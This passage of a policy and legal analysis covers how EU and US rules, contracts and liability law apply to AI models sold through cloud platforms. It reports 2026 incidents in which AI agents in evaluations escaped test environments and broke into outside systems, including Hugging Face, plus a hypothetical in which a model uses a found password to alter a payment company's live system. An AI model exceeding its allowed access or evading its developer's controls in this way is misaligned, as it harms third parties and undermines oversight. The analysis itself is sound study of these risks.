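A change of purpose can matter more. If the bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a software firm and starts using it to score loan applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the postponed rules. The software firm must help the bank and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Most suppliers will probably put such an exclusion in their contracts, and a bank that ignores it will have a provider's duties without the supplier's help.

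### What the developer must tell the bank

The EU AI Act requires Anthropic to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what it can do and where it is weak. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the forms of input and output, the technical means of connecting to it, and some information about the training data. The European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. Signatories, including Anthropic, agree to answer builders' requests for further information within 14 days in most cases.

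The list doesn't include newly discovered jailbreaks, changes to filters or incidents at other customers. Anthropic could comply fully without telling the bank that a classifier had started blocking a tenth of its debugging requests. The bank also has no matching duty to send information about a code-review tool back up the chain.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Fortune (2026), the office was adding 38 staff, reserved the right to interview companies' employees, and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role.

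Lawyers disagree about how far these powers go. The act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest power. He is right that a fine is the final sanction, but a company with annual sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, so most companies would probably comply with the request.

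The Commission needs the provider's cooperation, whereas the US Commerce Department could threaten criminal penalties in June. A European withdrawal would likely take longer and give customers more warning.

### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. The order assigns many tasks to federal agencies but requires nothing of developers.

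The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

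The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release, so the government could see a model long before a customer such as the bank does. The order also directs agencies to make covered models available, where appropriate, to defenders with fewer resources, including community banks and rural hospitals.

A separate part of the order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It coordinates the search for flaws so that agencies and companies don't duplicate each other's work, confirms that reported flaws are real, and helps decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches. Companies can choose whether to participate. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to K&L Gates (2026).

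The clearinghouse is for software flaws that AI might find or exploit, such as a hole Fable 5.2 might find in a common payment program. The order names no one for the bank to notify if Fable 5.2 itself misbehaves there.

### Anthropic's four commitments

When the June controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

- **Early access.** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers get the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
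- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials and let them test the new safeguards. It will also share its threat reports before publishing them and take part in the clearinghouse.
- **Research.** It will create teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

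Some of this work had already begun. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. The promise to notify officials of jailbreaks matters most for deployed models, because it might let the two sides discuss a finding before either has to act on it. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant", and it promised to notify officials "quickly" without setting a deadline. The commitments also don't include notice to cloud providers or customers, who received none in June. Anthropic wrote that strong regulation should turn such arrangements into rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

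### Is the federal arrangement voluntary?

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. It had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," OpenAI wrote. The preview was for a small group of partners whose participation the company had disclosed to the government. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Agencies had not yet written the voluntary framework, which was due by the start of August.

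The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, in practice, developers now need the government's permission. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, says the controls on Anthropic act as a threat to every other developer. It also says they starkly contradict the June 2 order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing.

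The practical argument is strong, because OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best product overnight. The contradiction is less clear. The order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Commerce relied on existing export-control law on June 12. Just Security argues that the administration needed a statute, existing or new, to impose licensing lawfully. If so, much depends on whether the courts would accept the export-control law as that statute, which Anthropic did not ask them to decide.

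The administration finalised the framework in August, but it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are not independent. Secrecy is reasonable for the hacking benchmarks, since they could show an attacker what to aim for. It is harder to justify for the procedure, which customers need to know to guess when a new model will become available or what might cause its withdrawal.

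Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The think tank's article describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must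 describe what kind of material they removed and why.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar and takes effect on the same day as New York's law. From 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which neither New York nor California requires.

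The audits could give a customer better information than the developer's own account, but the auditors will need a standard to audit against. Cotra's objection to confidential review, that nobody has settled how to measure the most serious risks, also applies to audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests its framework promised, but would find it much harder to certify that those were the right tests.

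A threshold based on computing power will also miss some capable models as training becomes more efficient. If Anthropic trained a future model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, that model would fall below California's threshold however capable it was.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
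- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's definition closely follows California's. Both definitions are narrow, which spares regulators from reading thousands of reports about minor errors but also excludes nearly every failure an ordinary customer would consider serious. California's emergency office treats the reports as confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries, so the bank would not learn from them which model was involved.

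### One incident under six rules

Suppose the bank, which has branches in Frankfurt and New York, lets its review tool run tests as well as read code. One night Fable 5.2 cannot get a test to pass. It finds a working password in an old file, uses it to enter the live system of a card-payment company, and changes a setting there. Card payments fail for most of the next day. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at the bank finds a record of these steps in the tool's logs.

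The bank now has the evidence. AWS has stored the prompts and answers, which it may delete after 30 days, but nobody there has opened them, and Anthropic is unaware of any of this.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does it cover this incident? | Does that party have the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | The bank, to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Probably, given the number of customers affected | Yes |
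| US federal banking rules | The bank, to its federal regulator | 36 hours after determining that the incident is serious enough | Probably | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Anthropic, to the AI Office | 5 days after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Only if someone tells it |
| SB 53 | Anthropic, to California's emergency office | 15 days after discovery | No, unless the damage is catastrophic | Only if someone tells it |
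| RAISE Act | Anthropic, to New York's new AI office | 72 hours | Probably not | Only if someone tells it |
| Anthropic's June commitments | Anthropic, to US officials | "Quickly" | Probably not, since this is neither a jailbreak nor misuse | Only if someone tells it |

By Tuesday morning, the bank has told its European supervisor that card payments failed and is about to tell its American one. Neither report goes to an AI regulator, and neither reporting rule requires the bank to contact Anthropic. The five-day period under the EU code starts only when the bank writes to Anthropic. If the bank emails on Friday, the period ends on Wednesday, March 10, nine days after the engineer found the logs.

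Classifying the tool as high-risk would not have helped. The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, and they require a deployer to notify the *provider of the system*. Because the bank built the system, it is also the provider and would be notifying itself.

California's rule on deception has a similar gap. The statute refers to a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, but on Bedrock, AWS and the bank do the monitoring. If the model had also hidden its steps from that monitoring, a lawyer could argue that deceiving a cloud provider doesn't count, even though the deception would be just as serious a warning for everyone else.

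New York may be better placed than the others to connect the reports. Its AI office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and banks licensed by the department must report cybersecurity incidents to it within 72 hours. If the bank has a New York licence, the same department would have the bank's account of the incident and authority over Anthropic. Someone there would still have to notice that the two reports concern the same incident.

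The gap seems easiest for the bank to close. It already has to write a report within a day, and sending the developer a version without confidential details would take little extra work. Anthropic could make this a condition of using the model, as it did with data retention, without waiting for a legislature to act.

### Agents that left their test environments

Incidents in 2026 challenged these rules before most of them had taken effect. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies were running the models without all the safeguards of the public versions.

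The dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for the Commission, a Reuters report (Foo, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest activity | May | April |
| First noticed by the developer | Late May, by one internal team | July 23, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
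| Affected organisations | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it with its agents | Anthropic notified three organisations on July 27; the two it reached had not noticed |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 |
| European Commission | Briefed by July 31 | Briefed by July 31 |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood Research, published August 26 | Under discussion with METR at the time of disclosure |

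In OpenAI's case, the victim noticed first and the developer traced the cause, but two of the victims in Anthropic's case did not know until Anthropic told them, about three months after the earliest incident. Anthropic found the incidents only by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, which it began doing because a competitor had published its own failure. A reporting deadline would not have made Anthropic report earlier, since deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident. A duty to monitor the tests as they ran would have helped more.

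OpenAI's dates also show how hard it can be to say when a company "discovers" an incident. An internal team saw unauthorised internet access and messages between agents in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand what this activity meant, and OpenAI did not link its agents to Hugging Face until July 20. California's 15-day period would have ended in mid-June if counted from late May, or on August 4 if counted from July 20.

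It is debatable whether the law applied. Agents that evade their developer's controls resemble the last item in California's definition, but OpenAI would first have had to judge that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is an example of the problem of many hands within a single company, because different people held the evidence and would have had to recognise a legal duty.

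In a later case, PYMNTS reported in September that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had taken over a communally edited German website in the spring and used it to communicate. The Commission did not say when OpenAI had filed the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly.

### Does the EU Act cover a test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI's incident was driven mainly by a model it had built for internal use only. On a broad reading of the exemption, the act would not cover that model, which was the most capable one involved.

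However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves a controlled environment. A company could reply that real-world testing means only tests planned for the real world, and that these tests were supposed to stay inside a controlled environment. The Commission has another argument, that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. It intends to decide this case by case.

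The German lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the act, called this "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its reading soon, and thinks the act would need updating if the broad reading of the exemption is correct.

The Commission's case is probably strongest for models that the companies were already selling. Opus 4.7 was involved in one of Anthropic's incidents, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The act requires the provider of a model on the market to assess systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. That requirement is harder to apply to OpenAI's internal model. The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events before August 2, when its enforcement powers began, though their duties as providers had applied for a year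 by then.

By early September, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the act. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers contested the act's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month. A formal decision would be the first real test of the exemption, and the companies could challenge it in court.

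### Should cloud providers have more duties?

AWS has few duties under any of these AI laws when it hosts someone else's model. The EU act's rules for distributors apply to companies that make AI *systems* available, so they don't cover a company that offers only a model. (For the models it trains itself, Amazon is a provider like Anthropic.) Older rules cover AWS's service rather than the models it hosts. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, and US banking rules require suppliers to tell banks about serious outages. In the card-payment example, Bedrock worked perfectly, so AWS would have nothing to report.

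In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model. This requirement would not have covered customers who only send prompts to a finished model.

The case for a reporting duty is that AWS, which reviews the Fable 5.2 traffic on Bedrock, could notice the same failure at several customers. If its reviewers see a model break into a payment company's systems, it seems odd that the law does not require them to tell anyone.

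AWS usually cannot tell an authorised security test from an attack by reading a few prompts. If it faced fines for missing an incident, it would have reason to read more confidential text and to suspend customers on weak evidence. Smaller cloud companies might stop hosting frontier models, leaving customers with fewer other providers to use in an outage.

A narrow duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could require AWS to report serious model failures that its reviewers have already confirmed, leaving out the customer's text, and would not require AWS to look for more. But as customers move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alerts will go to them and AWS will have less to report, so a duty on the customer would then be more useful.

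### Should evaluators have more duties?

State laws require developers to describe the role of outside evaluators but don't require the evaluators to report what they find. California law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk if assessing such risk is part of their job. METR's staff at Anthropic do much the same work but are not Anthropic employees.

In 2026, some incidents involved the evaluators' own test setups. Anthropic's three incidents all involved test environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company, after a misunderstanding between the two companies left an internet connection open. Reuters reported in August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had also given OpenAI's agents internet access. Agents also caused an incident during a UK AISI evaluation in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access under its normal procedures.

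Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a good attitude for a developer, but Irregular worked for both companies and could have warned one about a fault it found at the other. A legal duty to warn would override any confidentiality agreement that forbade it.

A broad duty for evaluators to report dangerous findings to a government would be riskier. A developer that expects every worrying result to reach a regulator may invite evaluators less often or show them less. A small nonprofit like METR could also spend much of its time on paperwork. The duty could also protect evaluators, since a developer could hardly accuse them of breaking an agreement by obeying the law, but only if the law also guaranteed their access.

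The case is much stronger for requiring whoever runs a test environment to monitor its connections and promptly tell the owner of any real system that a test reaches. The requirement would apply equally to developers, private testers and public institutes, whether or not the model was on the market. The organisations whose systems agents entered in 2026 had no contract with the testers and no say in the tests, so they could not have negotiated such a warning.

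## Who answers for harm

Suppose thieves exploit a flaw that Fable 5.2 missed in the bank's payment code and take $30 million from account holders. Payment law in the US and the EU generally makes the bank refund its customers. Under the bank's contracts, Anthropic and AWS owe it very little of that money.

### The terms the bank accepted

The bank has two contracts for one model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells the Claude models there on its own terms, while AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which have a nearly identical version for Bedrock, with AWS's customer agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated in June.

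| | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer covers outsiders' claims over what it submits | The customer is responsible for its content and covers outsiders' claims over it |
| Outputs | The customer must judge whether they suit its purpose; Anthropic covers intellectual property claims | The customer is responsible for what it generates; AWS covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property |
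| Misuse | The customer covers claims over use that breaks Anthropic's policies | The customer covers claims over any use of its account |
| Loss of service | Anthropic owes nothing for a suspension | AWS owes nothing beyond any agreed service credits |
| Most that one side can owe the other | 12 months' fees, except for the promises to cover outsiders' claims | 12 months' fees, with the same exception |

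If the bank spent $200,000 on Fable 5.2 in the year before the theft, it could recover at most that amount from Anthropic, which is less than 1% of its loss. It would probably recover less, because Anthropic supplies the model "as is", does not promise accurate answers, and leaves the customer to decide where a human should review them.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover outsiders' claims, have no such limit. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, and excludes those that arise from combining the model's output with other technology. A bank that merges code written by Claude into its own software may therefore get little protection from it. The bank's indemnity to AWS is much wider and covers claims over any use of the service.

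AWS also holds customers responsible for everything done under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. This is broader than the rule in AWS's Bedrock documentation, which makes customers responsible for their prompts and answers. In the payroll attack, the bank whose key the attacker stole would therefore be responsible to AWS for the attacker's requests.

Protection can be even weaker for new features. One version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provides no indemnity for beta services and limits Anthropic's liability for them to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. If that clause applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which were in public beta in late November, Anthropic would owe at most $1,000 for an attack that its detection software missed.

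Firms that build products on these models make similar arrangements with their own customers. Linear, which makes project-management software, now defends its customers against intellectual property claims, according to its *Terms of Service Changes* (2026). Customers cover claims over what they submit, and the same liability limits apply to both sides. Hyland makes document-management software. Under its *Additional AI Terms* (2026), models that it provides through Bedrock come with AWS's terms and, where applicable, the model developer's, so a Hyland customer may be bound by conditions from two companies it has never dealt with.

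Under these contracts, customers also bore their own losses from the June withdrawal. Anthropic may suspend a service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, and it then owes customers nothing for the consequences. Customers would have trouble suing the government too, because US law shields most discretionary decisions by federal officials from claims for damages.

### People who signed nothing

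In the earlier example, Fable 5.2 entered a card-payment company's live system. That company never agreed to any of these limits. It can sue the bank, Anthropic and AWS for its whole loss, and the contracts decide only who reimburses whom afterwards. If it sued AWS, the bank would have to cover AWS's costs. If it sued Anthropic, the bank and Anthropic might argue over whether the password the model found in an old file was an "input" that the bank had supplied.

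The company would also have to prove what happened. The best evidence is the text of the prompts and answers, but AWS may delete it after 30 days, and under zero data retention it may never be stored. A contract can require a party to hand over its records, but only those it kept. In August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the Hugging Face intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Such a request protects only records that still exist when it arrives, so it could come too late for a victim who took six weeks to notice an intrusion through Bedrock.

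Disputes between Anthropic and its customers go to binding arbitration, which is usually private. The public may therefore learn little about how arbitrators divide the blame, even if many customers claim compensation for bad output.

### Carelessness along a chain

Without a contract, an injured party usually relies on negligence. It must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a second human reviewer costs the bank $150,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $30 million theft from 2% to 1%. The reviewer prevents an expected loss of $300,000 a year, so under this test the bank would be careless to drop the reviewer.

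Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. They say that after published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, anyone who deploys an agent ought to expect such harm. Their argument weakens any claim by the bank that nobody could have predicted how the model would behave. It also weakens the same defence for Anthropic, which published three such incidents itself.

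Several careless parties can be liable for one loss, and a later mistake by one does not excuse an earlier mistake by another. Anthropic would point out that it told customers to check the model's answers. That is a good defence against the bank, but a weaker one against the card-payment company, which had no chance to check them.

The larger obstacle for that company is that, in most US states, someone who has lost only money generally cannot sue a stranger for negligence. The company could argue that the model damaged its property by changing a setting, but it might still fail to recover the fees it lost while payments were down.

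Courts have been less willing to let a company blame its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The supplier of an AI tool can also face claims, as well as the customer that uses it. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that job applicants could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose AI screened them, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

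### The maker of a part

Product liability is often easier for an injured person to prove, because many claims do not require proof of carelessness. The claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused injury or damaged property other than the product itself. When a product has several suppliers, American courts generally hold the maker of a component liable for the finished product if the component itself was defective, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it and the integration made the product defective.

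In the best-known AI case on this point, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, a start-up founded by former Google engineers, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the start-up's app, Character.AI. Google had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She held that Google could be liable as a component maker if, as Garcia alleged, it had substantially helped to integrate its models into the app. She also let Garcia pursue a separate claim that Google knowingly assisted the start-up's wrongdoing.

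In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle this and several other families' cases, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The judge's earlier ruling relied on allegations about what Google had contributed and what it knew. By that reasoning, Amazon's investment of billions in Anthropic would probably not be enough on its own to make Amazon liable. Hosting a finished model for the bank also seems a smaller contribution than helping to design an app around one.

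Plaintiffs are likely to sue several parties from the start, because they cannot yet know which one failed. After a data breach in November 2025, a California user sued both OpenAI and its supplier Mixpanel, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reported. Florida named more defendants in June 2026, when it sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally over ChatGPT. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT aided mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A judgment on the strict liability claim could do more than the Google case to establish when a chatbot counts as a product.

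### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has addressed liability for harm in its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product whether the buyer installs it or uses it through the cloud. Singhal (2026) notes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that it treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to show carelessness. Blycha and colleagues point out that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

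Suppose a German firm sells a home boiler whose controller uses a Claude model on Bedrock. The model misreads a sensor, the boiler overheats, and steam burns a resident. The boiler firm is liable as the manufacturer, and would be even if it had only put its brand on another company's boiler. Anthropic is also liable if a defect in the model made the boiler defective, because the boiler firm chose to build the model in. AWS could be liable for defective hosting, because the directive counts a digital service as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions.

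A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. Where no specific safety rule defines "substantial", the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must create or increase a hazard. A heating contractor that trained away the model's caution and resold the boiler could meet this test with very little computing power. The same change would not make the contractor the model's provider under the AI Act.

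If the resident presents a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold, while protecting trade secrets. If a company does not comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the resident shows that it is likely. These presumptions, which the companies can rebut, partly solve the problem of records that nobody kept.

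Each liable company is responsible for the full amount. Suppose the resident wins €1 million and the court attributes 70% of the fault to the boiler firm and 30% to Anthropic. If the boiler firm is bankrupt, Anthropic pays the full €1 million. If each company owed only its share, the resident would get €300,000. The companies cannot use their terms of service to reduce what they owe the resident, but they can divide the bill among themselves by contract.

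The bank could not claim under the directive because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it solely for work, and loss of data they never use for work. Stolen money and interrupted card payments are financial losses, which remain under each country's own law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

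Member states have until December 9 to write the new rules into national law, and it is unclear how many will be on time. In a country that is late, an injured person cannot invoke the directive itself against a private company and must sue under existing national law. Fable 5.2 came out a month before the new rules' start date, so even though a boiler sold in 2027 falls under the new rules, Anthropic could argue that the model inside it falls under the old ones. Those date from 1985 and do not clearly cover software.

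### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled.

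The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. Hugging Face, the victim, is not a plaintiff, so the case will not decide what OpenAI owes it. The state has named only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, though it may add up to 100 others. It has not named Irregular, the testing company whose misconfiguration reportedly gave the agents internet access. Unless the state adds Irregular, the case will clarify how much care a developer owes the public while testing, but little about how courts divide responsibility among suppliers.

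According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If both figures use the same definition of an incident, they are strong evidence for the claim that the company misled the public. They are weaker evidence that its precautions were inadequate, since a careful company that runs many tests could also record many failures.

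An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' practices are relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but a whole industry can fail to meet that standard.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. The case is weeks old, and the allegations remain unproven.

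### Who appears in the records of 1,901 incidents

Anyone making a claim has to know which companies were involved. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and used language models to assign up to three positions in each. Two of the positions, deployer and provider, follow the EU AI Act, under which the bank is both for its review tool. The third, the *upstream provider*, supplied the part that failed or through which the harm occurred. For the bank's missed flaw, that would be Anthropic.

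The coders marked each position as named, described without a name, or unknown. Two models that coded the same incidents agreed more closely on providers (0.86 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on deployers (0.66 to 0.84). In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, about 45%, the records did not include the name of any responsible organisation. Someone hurt by a scam or a deepfake may therefore have nobody to sue, even if the law allows a claim.

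The study then compared 1,901 of the incidents with what the companies had told their investors. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the risk types behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

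These figures use a standard that favors the companies, because a vague sentence about flawed algorithms could count as disclosure. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which supply many of the models inside other firms' products. That may be one reason counting upstream providers added only 53 incidents.

Whether a company provides or deploys a system matters most for liability. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. A few large providers, such as Tesla, account for much of the disclosure, so the gap may partly reflect those particular companies. Still, customers like the bank are often the first to pay, and their investors seem to receive the least warning. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is partly because a provider can change a system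 without telling those who deploy it.

### Control, knowledge or ability to pay

One principle would make the party with control pay, since it could have prevented the harm. In the card-payment incident, the bank let its tool run tests and left a working password in an old file, while Anthropic trained a model that treated the password as fair to use. Both had some control, and AWS had little. The best objection is that a company could escape liability by giving up control. A developer that published a model's weights could no longer monitor or recall the copies, and might owe less than one that kept its model behind filters. A court can avoid this by asking who had control at the time of the important decision, because only the developer could decide to publish the weights.

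Liability could instead fall on whoever knew of a danger and did nothing. This fits ordinary ideas of blame, and California relies on it when it alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But this rule can punish companies for looking for dangers. OpenAI could tell investigators about more than 80 incidents only because it had found them, and a company that never searched its records would have had fewer to admit. The usual remedy is to hold parties responsible for what they *should* have known, as Thompson does. That standard is hard to apply to a long chain of parties, because a court would have to decide what Anthropic should have known about a system prompt it could not see.

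Singhal combines the two and would hold people and institutions to account "according to their knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene". That seems a fair way to divide blame, but it does not ensure that the victim gets paid. If a small software firm with $2 million had built the bank's tool and caused the $30 million loss, a court could put all the blame on the firm and the bank would still recover very little.

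Making the richest party pay would solve that problem, but Amazon would then in effect insure every product built on Bedrock, including against mistakes it could not have prevented. It would probably raise its prices or turn small firms away. Requiring the small firm to carry insurance would be fairer. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for whoever deploys an agent would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Insurers need records of past losses to set prices, but companies report few of their incidents.

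In the most convincing arrangement, the victim first collects the full amount from any party that contributed materially to the harm, and the parties then divide the cost according to what each controlled and should have known. The directive does roughly this for physical injuries in the EU. For financial losses between businesses, the contracts override that division. Even if an arbitrator found that Anthropic's training was mostly to blame for the missed flaw, the bank would still bear at least $29.8 million of the $30 million.

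## Incentives to invest in safety when the work is shared

Under its contract with the bank, Anthropic would owe at most $200,000 for a theft that cost $30 million. The contract therefore gives Anthropic very little additional reason to make Fable 5.2 careful, though it has other reasons, such as its reputation with every other customer. More generally, each party pays in full for its own precautions, while everyone who might have suffered the loss shares the benefit, so each party may do less than the group needs. Economists use the term "free riding" for relying on other people's precautions and saving the cost of one's own.

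### A small example with invented figures

Suppose a failure costs 100 and happens with probability e^(−x), where x is the total safety effort of everyone involved. A unit of effort costs 10, whoever makes it. With no effort the failure is certain, and each full unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

A party that bore the whole loss would add effort until any more would cost more than it saved. After x units of effort, further effort saves 100 × e^(−x) per unit and costs 10 per unit, so the party stops when e^(−x) = 0.1. This occurs at x = ln 10, or about 2.3 units, and leaves a 10% risk.

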